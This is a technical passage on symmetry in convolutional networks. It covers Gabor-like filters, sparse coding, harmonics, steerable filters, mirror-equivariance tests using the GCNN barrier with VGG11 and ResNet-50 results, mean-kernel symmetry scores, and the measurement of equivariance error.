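Selecting the best-fitting filters can also raise the score. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) uses a similar architecture and analyzes only the 48 filters that correlated best with their fitted Gabors. This is reasonable for a study of oriented filters, but an average over those 48 would exaggerate how Gabor-like the whole layer is. Without the extra layer in front, the same network's first layer contained a mixture of oriented filters and round, Gaussian-like ones.

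Small filters are easy to fit with a Gabor function. A full Gabor has eight parameters, including the amplitude A, and a 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights. A good fit to a filter that small is weak evidence that it is Gabor-like unless random filters of the same size fit much worse.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) includes a random baseline of this kind. The paper's score, which needs no fitting, is the highest value in a filter's Fourier spectrum divided by the mean value. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the filters scored 1.99 ± 0.52, against 1.73 ± 0.45 for random ones. The trained filters looked like patches of opposing colors, not stripes. So training on photographs doesn't always produce Gabors, at least at this small scale.

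A plain wave with no window would get an even higher spectral score than a Gabor, so a separate test of localization is useful. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, use the inverse participation ratio:

IPR(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

It equals 1 if a single weight is nonzero and 1/D if all D weights have the same size. The value for a Gabor filter lies in between, since the filter covers several pixels but not the whole image.

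### Sparse coding and independent components

The link between Gabors and photographs is older than modern CNNs. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, set out to explain why many neurons in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented patterns. Their method, sparse coding, approximates each image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns, Σ aᵢbᵢ(x, y). It adjusts the patterns bᵢ and the coefficients aᵢ to minimize

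squared reconstruction error + c Σ log(1 + (aᵢ/s)²)

where c and s are constants. The second term favors codes in which a few coefficients do most of the work. With s = 1, for example, the coefficients (1, 1) cost 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, while (√2, 0) costs log 3 ≈ 1.10, although the sum of squares is 2 in both cases.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. The patterns were random at first, and the vast majority became localized, oriented stripes. Together they covered a range of positions, orientations and scales.

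The localized stripes reflect something about photographs, since the method does not produce them from all data. Olshausen and Field tested it on artificial images built from a few single pixels, a few full-width gratings or a few Gabors, and it recovered pixels, gratings and Gabors respectively.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached a similar result with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output doesn't help predict the others. ICA learned 144 filters from 17,595 patches of four natural scenes, and many of these filters were localized and oriented. The ICA filters also had sparser outputs than the other filters in the paper's comparison.

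Principal component analysis (PCA) produces very different filters from the same kind of data. It finds perpendicular patterns that capture as much variance as possible, using only the correlations between pairs of pixels. If these correlations depend only on the offset between the two pixels, the principal components are waves that fill the whole patch. Olshausen and Field note that the components look identical for images that have the same amplitude at each frequency as the original data but random phases. Random phases destroy edges, because an edge requires waves of many frequencies to line up at one place. Localized filters must therefore come from structure that pairwise correlations do not capture.

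### The first layer of trained networks

Sparse coding and ICA do not use labels, but image classifiers, which are trained to predict labels, learn similar filters. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) found Gabor-like filters both in the first layer of AlexNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and among the independent components of ImageNet patches.

Ricci and colleagues also followed three CNNs through training and measured the excess kurtosis of their first-layer responses. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardized response, minus 3, so it is zero for a Gaussian distribution and large when most responses are near zero and a few are extreme. The kurtosis rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and snapshots of AlexNet show Gabors emerging at the same time. This timing fits the idea that classifiers learn the same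 non-Gaussian structure as ICA, but it doesn't show that they learn it for the same reason.

The training signal also affects the filters. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes Gabor-like edge detectors among the 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34. Filters throughout the layer became smoother when the network learned only from the soft labels of a model for event data, which record changes in brightness. When training also included a strong ordinary classification objective, the filters stayed close to the usual ones.

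### Every filter from one Gabor

According to Olah and colleagues, a fully connected network trained on images learns Gabor filters repeatedly at different positions, orientations and scales. A CNN gets the shifted copies from its architecture, but the first layer of InceptionV1 still contains many filters that differ mainly in rotation, scale or hue.

Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, built this repetition into a model by replacing the separately learned patterns of sparse coding with transformed versions of a single filter. Each version had a random rotation, a shift of up to 15 pixels in each direction, and separate horizontal and vertical scaling by factors between about 0.67 and 1.65. They trained the model by passing the reconstruction error back through every transformation and adding up the resulting corrections to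 the filter.

The filter became a Gabor-like edge detector. When Bergstra and colleagues reconstructed new CIFAR-10 images using only the largest coefficients, their model needed about half as many as standard sparse coding to reach the same error. It could learn its filter from 100 images, whereas standard sparse coding needs enough data to learn a Gabor separately at many locations. When trained on 5,000 images, the larger standard dictionaries contained copies of whole training images.

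This shows that copies of one filter are enough to represent small photographs well. But Bergstra and colleagues specified the transformations in advance, so we can't conclude that a network will learn those copies by itself.

### From copies to harmonics

A harmonic is a wave that completes a whole number of cycles over a set of positions or angles. Unlike a Gabor, it has the same amplitude everywhere. Over N evenly spaced angles, the harmonic of frequency k has the value e^(2πikn/N) at angle n. Its real part is a cosine and its imaginary part is a sine.

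The responses of rotated copies can be rewritten in terms of harmonics. Suppose that N copies at evenly spaced orientations respond with r₀, r₁, …, rₙ and so on at the center of rotation. Rotating the image by one step passes each response to the next copy, so the new response is r′ₙ = rₙ₋₁, and the last copy's response passes to the first. The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each harmonic the list contains:

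R(k) = Σ rₙ e^(−2πikn/N)

Putting the shifted responses into this sum and writing m for n − 1 gives

R′(k) = Σ rₘ e^(−2πik(m+1)/N) = e^(−2πik/N) R(k)

The factor in front has size 1, so the rotation changes the phase of R(k) but not its size. In the earlier example with four edge filters, a quarter turn changed the responses from 5, 2, 0, 0 to 0, 5, 2, 0:

| k | R(k) before | R(k) after | Factor |
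|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 − 2i | −2 − 5i | −i |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 + 2i | −2 + 5i | i |

The original responses changed places, while each R(k) was only multiplied by its own factor. The magnitudes of the four R(k) values (7, √29, 3 and √29) stayed the same, so a later layer could use them as invariant features. One can also test suspected copies by rotating the image by one step and checking whether each R(k) is multiplied by the predicted factor. This relation holds exactly only for evenly spaced copies, so InceptionV1's curve detectors cannot match it exactly.

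The two descriptions contain the same information, since the Fourier transform is reversible, but a ReLU affects them differently. Reordering a list of responses and then applying a ReLU gives the same result as applying the ReLU first, but the order matters for phase changes. The quarter turn changes the real and imaginary parts of R(1) from (5, −2) to (−2, −5), which a ReLU reduces to (5, 0) and (0, 0) respectively. This agrees with Bökman and Kahl's result about hidden actions in ReLU layers. Harmonics are therefore more plausible in responses before a ReLU, or in networks with a different activation function.

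### Steering a filter to any angle

Some filters need only two copies to cover every angle. The simplest example in *Filter Banks* is the first derivative of a Gaussian, which is proportional to x times a round Gaussian window. Rotating this filter by an angle a replaces x by x cos a + y sin a and leaves the window unchanged. The rotated filter is therefore a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical ones. Filtering is linear, so the same holds for the responses:

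response at angle a = cos(a) × horizontal response + sin(a) × vertical response

Suppose the edge filters in the example have this form. The horizontal response is 5 and the vertical one is 2, so a filter at 30 degrees would respond with 0.866 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.33. The strongest response at any angle is √29 ≈ 5.39, at about 22 degrees. This maximum equals the magnitude of R(1) in the table, because R(1) = 5 − 2i contains the same two numbers. A ReLU discards negative responses, but the filters at 180 and 270 degrees preserve them with the opposite sign. The responses of all four copies after the ReLU therefore hold the same information as those of the first two before it.

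*The design and use of steerable filters* (Freeman and Adelson, 1991) developed this idea into a general method for building filters of arbitrary orientation from a few basis filters. The number needed depends on how sharply the filter responds to orientation. In polar coordinates, with radius r and angle α, a filter can be written as a sum of angular harmonics cₙ(r)e^(inα), and rotating the filter changes only the phase of each harmonic. The number of basis filters needed equals the number of nonzero terms, which is one for a round spot, two for the first derivative, and three for the second derivative.

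A Gabor has infinitely many such terms, so a finite set of rotated Gabors can only approximate the ones at angles in between. The approximation may be good for a broadly tuned filter. A researcher who finds no copy at 45 degrees should therefore check whether a weighted sum of the existing filters reproduces one before reporting a gap. Steerable networks build in filters whose rotated copies are exact weighted sums of a fixed set.

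### Why filters are localized

The two main explanations for these filters predict different shapes. The first, efficient coding, holds that filters reflect the structure of natural images. Because edges are local, the filters should be local, with copies at the positions and orientations where edges are common. If edges are rarer at some orientations, there may be fewer copies at those orientations. Removing the edges from the images while keeping the pairwise correlations between pixels should turn the filters into waves.

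The other explanation starts from invariance. Requiring a network's output to stay the same under a group of transformations restricts its weights, whatever the images contain. This explanation predicts that the filters will be harmonics of the group. For shifts that wrap around at the border, these are waves across the whole image.

Ingrosso and Goldt ran an experiment that separates the effects of edges and symmetry in the data. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons to distinguish two classes of artificial images, which differed in how far the correlations between pixels extended. The images had sharp edges, and shifting them did not change their statistics. About half of the neurons learned localized filters, and the others learned combinations of a few waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same pairwise correlations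 and the same shift symmetry, no neuron learned a localized filter. Shift symmetry therefore cannot by itself explain localization.

In further runs, the localized filters covered the whole input and resembled those of a CNN trained on the same task, so the fully connected network had learned the shifted copies of filters that a CNN has by design. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) supports the role of edges in another setting. Repeatedly removing the smallest weights of a fully connected network left localized filters, but not when the training data had only Gaussian statistics.

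Non-Gaussian data do not always produce localized filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, analyzed a single ReLU neuron on a similar task. It learned a localized filter when each pixel's distribution had sufficiently negative excess kurtosis, for example when pixels took only two values, but not when the excess kurtosis was sufficiently positive. They also tested three elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. All three produced plain waves or nearly constant weights, within 4 to 10% of a fitted sinusoid.

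One of these distributions gives responses with infinite kurtosis, so high kurtosis in the responses doesn't guarantee localized filters. This makes the rise that Ricci and colleagues measured harder to interpret. Unlike the neuron, ICA learned localized filters even from pixels with positive excess kurtosis, so the similarity between ICA and trained networks may have more than one cause. The neurons in this model also showed no preference for orientation or phase, so the analysis explains a Gabor's localized envelope but not yet its oscillation.

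### What invariance implies about the weights

The strongest mathematical result for the other explanation is a theorem by Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*. It concerns a finite group and inputs that assign one number to each element of the group, such as one brightness value to each of N positions on a ring. The weights are complex numbers. For a group in which the order of transformations doesn't matter, the theorem makes three assumptions:

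- The output is invariant, and transforming the input has the same effect on it as applying the reverse transformation to the weights.
- If two sets of weights compute the same function and each unit's weights have the same overall size in both, then they differ only by a phase factor for each unit. Marchetti and colleagues call this property unitary symmetries.
- No unit has all its weights equal to zero.

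Under these assumptions, each unit's weights form a harmonic of the group, multiplied by a constant. On the ring, the weight at position n is u e^(−2πikn/N) for some frequency k and constant u. If there are also as many units as positions, and the weight vectors of different units are perpendicular and equal in size, the layer computes the complete Fourier transform, up to a phase factor for each unit. For groups in which the order of operations matters, such as rotations combined with reflections, the harmonics can be matrices instead of single numbers, and the third assumption is then stricter.

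The ring shows why this is plausible. Shifting the input by one position doesn't change the output, so shifting the weights by one position doesn't change the function. By the second assumption, the shifted weights are the old ones times a phase factor. Each weight is therefore the previous one times the same factor. After N steps we return to the first weight, so the product of these factors must be 1, and the weights must form a harmonic.

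The same reasoning excludes Gabors. A phase factor has size 1, so the weights must be equally large at every position. Shifting a Gabor moves its window, and multiplying by a phase factor can't do that. An invariant network can still use Gabors by summing the responses of shifted copies, but a shift then exchanges the units. This violates the second assumption, that each unit keeps its own weights up to a phase.

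Ordinary CNNs also fall outside the theorem because their weights are real numbers. Marchetti and colleagues extend the result to the first layer of some deep networks, but this layer must have complex, mutually perpendicular weights and a smooth activation function, which excludes a standard ReLU. Rotation moves an image's pixels around many rings, and the theorem applies to each ring separately, but the theory doesn't fully cover a pixel at the exact center, which stays in place.

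Where the assumptions hold, one can recover the group itself from the weights. On the ring, multiplying a harmonic's values at positions g and h gives its value at g + h, which shows how transformations combine. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks to give the same output for an input and its transformed copy, with a penalty that pushed the weights toward a Fourier transform. From these weights they recovered the correct multiplication tables of several groups, including the symmetries of a triangle. In most runs, the recovery still worked when they added noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5.

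Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover localized filters. They suggest extending it to groupoids, in which only some pairs of transformations can be combined, so a symmetry could hold in a small region without holding across the whole image.

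## Testing the weights for mirror symmetry

Inspecting filters reveals families of copies, but it doesn't give a single figure for how symmetric a whole network is. Bökman and Kahl proposed one in 2023 for left-right mirroring. They reflect every filter in a network, reorder the channels, and check how closely the result matches the original. Mirroring is a convenient symmetry to start with because its group has only two elements and most people who train image classifiers already assign a photograph and its mirror image to the same class. A property of ReLU makes reordering the channels a sensible way to look for the symmetry.

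### Why ReLU leads to exchanged channels

Suppose transforming the image multiplies the list of values x entering a ReLU by an invertible matrix A, and the list leaving it by an invertible matrix B. Then ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) must hold for every x. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is possible only if A = B = PD, where P is a permutation that reorders the units and D multiplies each unit by a positive number.

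The proof by Bökman and Kahl is short. Let x be −1 in one place and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(x) is zero, so ReLU(Ax) must also be zero, and A therefore has no negative entries. Changing the −1 to +1 shows that A = B. Suppose that some row of A had two positive entries, p and q. If x is −q in the place that p multiplies, p in the place that q multiplies, and 0 elsewhere, then that row of Ax is −pq + pq = 0. But ReLU replaces the −q with 0, so the same row of B ReLU(x) is pq, which is not zero. Each row therefore has exactly one positive entry, so A has the form PD.

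Other activation functions allow different actions. According to Godfrey and colleagues, a sigmoid allows only reordering, while a layer without an activation function allows any invertible matrix.

Mirroring an image twice restores it, so applying PD twice must change nothing. A channel that stays in place must therefore have a scale factor of 1. The other channels swap in pairs, and if the swap multiplies one channel by d, it must multiply the other by 1/d.

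### The condition on the filters

In a CNN, mirroring the image also mirrors each feature map. If we ignore the scale factors, a convolutional layer is equivariant to mirroring when its filters satisfy

τ(ψ) = P₁ψP₀

Here ψ is the layer's full set of filters, τ mirrors each small grid of weights, P₀ reorders the input channels and P₁ reorders the output channels. This condition, called the kernel constraint, means that mirroring every filter must have the same effect as permuting the channels.

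For example, two filters that each cover three pixels in a row might have weights (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1). They respond to the pixels 3, 1, 4 with 5 and 6, and to the mirrored pixels 4, 1, 3 with 6 and 5. Each filter is the mirror image of the other, so P₁ swaps them. P₀ does nothing because the input is a grayscale image, which has only one channel.

The next layer receives both channels, so each of its filters has two grids of weights. Suppose one filter has the weights (5, 1, 0) for the first channel and (0, 3, 2) for the second. Its partner must have the same grids, mirrored and exchanged, which gives (2, 3, 0) for the first channel and (0, 1, 5) for the second. A filter can also satisfy the constraint without a partner if its own two grids mirror each other, as (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 1) do.

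This is the condition that Olah and colleagues gave for equivariant circuits, applied to mirroring. A group-equivariant CNN (GCNN) enforces it by tying the weights. Tying them in the 11-layer network VGG11 reduces the number of separate weights from 9.23 million to 4.61 million.

### Whether an equivariant network needs equivariant layers

The kernel constraint applies layer by layer, but training usually rewards only the right output. For one small class of networks, Bökman and Kahl prove that an equivariant output requires equivariant layers. Take f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x), where both weight matrices are square and invertible. Let R₀ be the action on the input and R₂ the action on the output. If f is equivariant, then

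W₂ReLU(W₁R₀x) = R₂W₂ReLU(W₁x)

Writing y for W₁x and multiplying both sides by the inverse of W₂ gives

ReLU(W₁R₀W₁⁻¹y) = W₂⁻¹R₂W₂ReLU(y)

This has the form ReLU(Ay) = B ReLU(y), so A and B must equal the same PD. Therefore W₁R₀ = PDW₁, so the first layer is equivariant, with PD as the hidden action. The second layer is equivariant for the same reason.

Invertibility is a strong assumption. The earlier example of a hidden unit with an output weight of zero violates it, and trained networks contain dead units. Their layers also often differ in width, so their weight matrices are not square.

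A network may also have too few units to be equivariant in every layer. Suppose a network with a single hidden unit has to compute |x|, which doesn't change when x changes sign. An equivariant hidden layer would have to respond identically to x and −x, which forces its weight to be zero, so the network always outputs 0. The non-equivariant network ReLU(x) is right for every positive x, so if positive and negative inputs are equally common, its average error is half that of the equivariant network. With two hidden units, an equivariant network can compute |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

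Bökman and Kahl apply this idea to the case mentioned earlier, in which every image contains a feature in several orientations. The texture of an elephant's skin may be a natural example, because it appears in many orientations in a single photograph. If a CNN has only one filter, it does best to detect one version of a shape, such as the left-facing one. An equivariant layer would need a mirror-symmetric filter, which matches the shape less well. However, the one-sided filter would fail on an image with only right-facing shapes, so its invariance depends on the data.

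The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues, described earlier, requires the network's function to determine its weights up to relabeling and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer has a region of weight settings with this property. They also constructed a region without it, where the weights can vary in other ways without changing the function, even though no unit is removable. A trained network could be in either region, so the theorem may not apply to it.

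Shahverdi and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with a penalty for treating mirrored images differently. With the tanh activation, the first-layer filters were either symmetric or had mirrored partners, some with the opposite sign, as tanh permits. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, many filters instead had negated copies, especially in a network trained to reproduce its input. A filter and its negated copy can together let a signal bypass the activation function, as pairs of ReLU units can.

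To measure the effect, they fitted a linear map from the features of an image to those of its mirror image. In the networks that reproduce their input, the map's median error was 3% of the size of the features after the tanh layer and 40% after the GELU layer, though the latter fell to 11% after the next linear layer. So a network can learn mirror symmetry even if one of its hidden layers has no clean exchange of units. A test that checks only for exchanges would underestimate the symmetry of such a network.

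### A network and its mirrored twin

The mirror test grew out of a question about how separately trained networks differ. Reordering a network's hidden channels, along with the weights applied to them, doesn't change what the network computes. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that such reorderings account for most of the difference between two solutions found by ordinary training. According to this permutation conjecture, if the networks are wide enough, it should be possible to average their weights with almost no loss after a suitable reordering.

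Bökman and Kahl apply the permutation conjecture to a network and an imagined twin. The twin starts with mirrored copies of the same random filters and trains on mirrored copies of the same images in the same order. Its filters remain exact mirror images of the original's throughout training, apart from effects of downsampling at the image borders. If every image is as likely as its mirror image, training is as likely to produce the twin as the original. By the permutation conjecture, some reordering of channels should then bring the two sets of weights close together. If applying that reordering twice restores the original order, the original network approximately satisfies the kernel constraint. They therefore conjecture that most CNNs trained on mirror-symmetric data are close to GCNNs.

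The evidence for the general conjecture is mixed. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) found no barrier between wide residual networks after reordering, but thin networks remained unconnected. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, still found large barriers between 20-layer residual networks of standard and double width. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the evidence supports only a weak version of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering. This version is enough for the argument about twins, which involves only one pair. The mirror conjecture could also be true where the general one fails, because a network has much more in common with its twin than with a network that started from different random weights.

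### Computing the GCNN barrier

The twin requires no training of its own, since mirroring the filters of the finished network produces it. The test then has five steps:

1. Copy the network and mirror every filter in the copy.
2. Run training images through both networks and pair up their channels one to one, so that the total similarity between paired activations is as high as possible.
3. Reorder the copy's channels to match the original's, and average the two sets of weights.
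4. Rescale and shift each channel of the averaged network so that its mean and spread match those in the two networks.
5. Compute (a − m)/a, where a is the mean test accuracy of the original and the copy, and m is the accuracy of the averaged network.

The GCNN barrier is the relative drop in accuracy when a network's weights are averaged with those of its mirrored copy. For example, one 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) and its mirrored copy both had an accuracy of 80.3%, and the averaged network had 75.9%. The barrier is (80.3 − 75.9)/80.3, or about 5.5%.

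Step 4 uses REPAIR, a method from Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022). Averaging two imperfectly matched channels cancels part of their variation. If the channels have equal variance and a correlation of c, their average has (1 + c)/2 times that variance. Jordan and colleagues found that matched channels in separately trained networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so averaging them leaves about 70% of the variance. This loss of variance tends to accumulate over the layers, and in a 35-layer network the last activations became almost constant. REPAIR corrects the statistics so that this effect does not dominate the barrier.

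An exact GCNN should have a barrier of zero, because its mirrored copy has the same weights after the right reordering. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) states that averaging a set of weights over all transformations in a group gives the closest equivariant weights. So for other networks, if applying the channel pairing twice restores the original order, step 3 moves the network to the nearest GCNN with that pairing, and the barrier is the accuracy lost in that move, apart from the correction in step 4.

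### Results for VGG11 and ResNet-50

Bökman and Kahl trained 24 networks of each of seven types on CIFAR-10 and kept the runs that succeeded, 18 to 24 per type. All but one type used mirrored copies of the training images. Some also had an invariance loss, a penalty on the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. The invariance error in the table is the size of this difference divided by the average size of the two outputs.

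| VGG11 version | Accuracy | Invariance error | GCNN barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored training images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Mirrored training images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Invariance loss after 20% of training | 90.2% | 0.13 | 1.3% |
| Invariance loss throughout | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| First two layers built as GCNN | 90.2% | 0.27 | 3.1% |
| The same, with late invariance loss | 91.5% | 0.12 | 0.8% |
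| All layers built as GCNN | 89.9% | 0.00 | 0.1% |

The invariance loss applies only to the output, yet it brought the weights of the whole network close to those of a GCNN. In the first layer, nearly every filter was either symmetric or had a mirrored partner. Augmentation alone had a much weaker effect. Merging an ordinary augmented network with its mirror image gave a barrier of 4.0%, compared with 5.1% for merging two separately trained networks of this type, so such a network is only somewhat closer to its mirror image than to an unrelated network. For networks trained with the invariance loss throughout, the barriers were 0.2% with the mirror image and 3.7% between separately trained networks.

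The ResNet-50 results are for ImageNet. The first three networks learned from labels, two of them with the older and newer training recipes from the software library Torchvision. The last four are self-supervised: they learned features without labels, partly by producing similar features for mirrored and otherwise altered versions of the same photograph.

| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier without REPAIR | GCNN barrier |
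|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 80.3% | 0.28 | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| Older recipe | 76.1% | 0.23 | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Older recipe, invariance loss | 75.4% | 0.07 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| BYOL | 70.4% | 0.29 | 19.0% | 11.8% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 0.17 | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 0.16 | 13.6% | 8.1% |
| SimSiam | 68.3% | 0.17 | 25.2% | 12.1% |

Averaging with the mirrored copy lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 2.9 percentage points for the two standard recipes. When Jordan and colleagues merged two separately trained ResNet-50s, accuracy fell by 20 points, even with REPAIR. This difference supports the mirror conjecture better than the CIFAR-10 results for augmentation alone do, though it compares results from two different papers.

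The image size affects these figures. ResNet-50 halves the width of its feature maps five times, and at the usual image width of 224 pixels, each halving starts from an even number. A filter that moves two pixels at a time then covers the left and right edges differently, so mirroring its weights is not quite the same as mirroring the image. At a width of 225, each halving starts from an odd number and this difference disappears. With an invariance loss, changing to 225 lowered the barrier from 0.5% to 0.007%.

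Without an invariance loss, however, the barrier for the older recipe rose from 3.8% to 5.6%. The accuracy of the averaged network barely changed (72.5% against 72.2%). The main difference was that the mirrored copy no longer lost accuracy, which raised the baseline a in the formula. The barrier can therefore be lower partly because the mirrored copy is less accurate. It is safer to test at a size where mirroring is exact, or at least to report all three accuracies.

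### What a high barrier can mean

The self-supervised networks DINO, MoCo v3 and SimSiam have lower invariance errors than the two standard supervised networks but much higher barriers. They may be less symmetric internally than at the output, for instance because they detect some textures in only one orientation. The barriers could also be high because the test failed to find a symmetry that exists.

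Channel matching makes mistakes. In a GCNN, where the correct pairs are known, Bökman and Kahl report that their method missed some of them, mainly because many filters were close to zero and so hard to tell apart. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reports that matching by weights perfectly recovered a random shuffle of channels in VGG11 and an 18-layer residual network. Recovering a shuffle is easier than finding mirror pairs, because each shuffled channel has an exact counterpart, while a learned mirror image is usually only approximate.

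The test also does not account for the scale factors that ReLU allows. For example, one unit may have input and output weights of 1, while its mirrored partner has weights of 4 and 1/4. Both have the same effect on the output, since each pair of weights has a product of 1. Averaging them gives weights of 2.5 and 0.625, with a product of about 1.56, so the averaged network is different even though the original was perfectly symmetric. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some networks with activations of this kind, the barrier between two equally good solutions can be arbitrarily large. The negated copies that Shahverdi and colleagues found with GELU are another form of symmetry that no permutation would reveal.

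Finally, some networks may lose more accuracy than others when their weights are changed. Merging pairs of separately trained DINO or SimSiam networks would show how much they lose in general, but Bökman and Kahl compare all their ResNet-50s with the 20-point loss from merging supervised ones. Without this control, the barriers for self-supervised networks are weak evidence that these networks lack mirrored channels.

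A low barrier is easier to interpret, except in very wide networks. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged separately trained networks without matching their channels. For a 20-layer residual network with 32 times the usual width, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points with matching. The averaged network behaved much like an ensemble of the two originals, so its accuracy did not show that their weights were similar. Repeating the mirror test with a random channel order would show whether a low barrier arises in this way.

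### Symmetry in the average filter

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, use a much simpler test, which needs no images and no matching. They average all the grids of weights in a layer into one mean kernel K, divide it by its overall size to get K̂, and compute

S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖

The sum runs over the seven rotations and reflections of a square other than the identity, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A kernel that is unchanged by all seven scores 1. A 3 by 3 vertical edge filter, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, scores 0.31, and random kernels of that size average about 0.4.

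If a layer satisfies the kernel constraint, its mean kernel must be mirror-symmetric, because reordering the channels doesn't affect the average. An asymmetric mean kernel is therefore evidence that the layer is not equivariant. Filters that violate the constraint can also have a symmetric average, so a symmetric mean kernel is only weak evidence of equivariance. For example, the filters (3, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2) average to (1.5, 0, 1.5), but neither is symmetric or has a mirrored partner.

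The symmetry appears during training. Mean kernels were far more symmetric in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet than in an untrained one. In the trained network, symmetry scores were lowest in the first layer and tended to rise with depth. Networks trained on CIFAR and on Places365, a collection of scenes, also scored high, but one trained to count heads did not. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that randomly mirroring the training images increased the symmetry and that drastically shrinking the network reduced it.

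They suggest that the symmetry arises because rotating an object or scene leaves its label unchanged, but that can't be the whole explanation. A network that reads house numbers scored high in most layers, although a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A network trained on sound recordings also scored high in most layers. Pictures of sound usually have time on one axis and frequency on the other, so there is no reason to expect a quarter turn to preserve the label.

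Architecture also affects the score. In ResNet-18, it dropped sharply at layers that move their filters two pixels at a time. At an image width of 224, these layers use the zeros added around the border only on the left and top, and the filters adapt to this imbalance. The same imbalance affected the mirrored ResNet-50s. Training on images of width 225, treating the border differently, or blurring before downsampling made the mean kernels more symmetric.

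To see whether this helps in practice, Alsallakh and colleagues retrained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, with a padding method that avoids the imbalance. They measured how many pixels kept the correct corresponding label when the image was mirrored or shifted:

| Padding | Mirror consistency | Shift consistency | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 91.4% | 95.4% | 60.5% |
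| Balanced method | 93.6% | 98.1% | 60.7% |

Both versions had trained on randomly mirrored and cropped images, so this augmentation had not removed the imbalance. The gain may come from the more symmetric weights, but the new padding also changes how the network treats image borders, which could improve consistency directly. Separating the two effects would require changing the symmetry of the weights while keeping the padding the same.

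## Measuring equivariance error at the output

Equivariance error at the output is measured by running the network on a transformed input and comparing the result with the transformed original output. The task usually determines how the output should change, so this method doesn't require pairing up channels. Comparing a network's weights with their mirror images does, and a poor pairing can hide a symmetry.

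### The formula and its choices

The basic measure is the average size of the difference between the two sides of the equation that defines equivariance:

E(f) = average over x and g of ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖

Suppose a network outputs two numbers, and flipping the image should swap them. The network outputs f(x) = (3, 1) for an image and f(gx) = (1, 2) for the flipped image. Swapping the original output gives (1, 3). Subtracting this from f(gx) gives (0, −1), which has length 1, so the equivariance error is 1. The average length of the two outputs is (√10 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.70, and dividing the error by this average gives a relative error of 0.37.

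If we assumed instead that a flip should leave the output unchanged, we would compare (1, 2) with (3, 1). The difference is then (−2, 1), which has a length of 2.24, or 0.83 in relative terms. This is the invariance error. The same two outputs can therefore look fairly symmetric or very asymmetric, depending on the action we assume:

| Measure | Flip should swap the outputs | Flip should change nothing |
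|---|---|---|
| Size of the difference | 1 | 2.24 |
| Relative difference | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Same top output? | Yes | No |

The table also shows the effect of the distance measure. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two outputs, and by that standard the network swaps them almost perfectly. The choice of measure can decide the result of a comparison between models. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, compared models trained from pretrained weights with models trained from random weights. The two kinds tended to differ in invariance, but which kind was more invariant depended on the distance measure.

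The error needs to be normalized because multiplying all of a network's outputs by ten also multiplies the error by ten, without making the network any less equivariant. Dividing by the size of the output fixes this but can be misleading when all outputs have a large part in common. Suppose a network outputs (100, 100) for one image and (100, 101) for another, and rotating the first image changes its output by 1. The change is only 0.7% of the output's size, but it is as large as the difference between the two images' outputs. Dividing by the typical distance between outputs for different images would show that the change is large.

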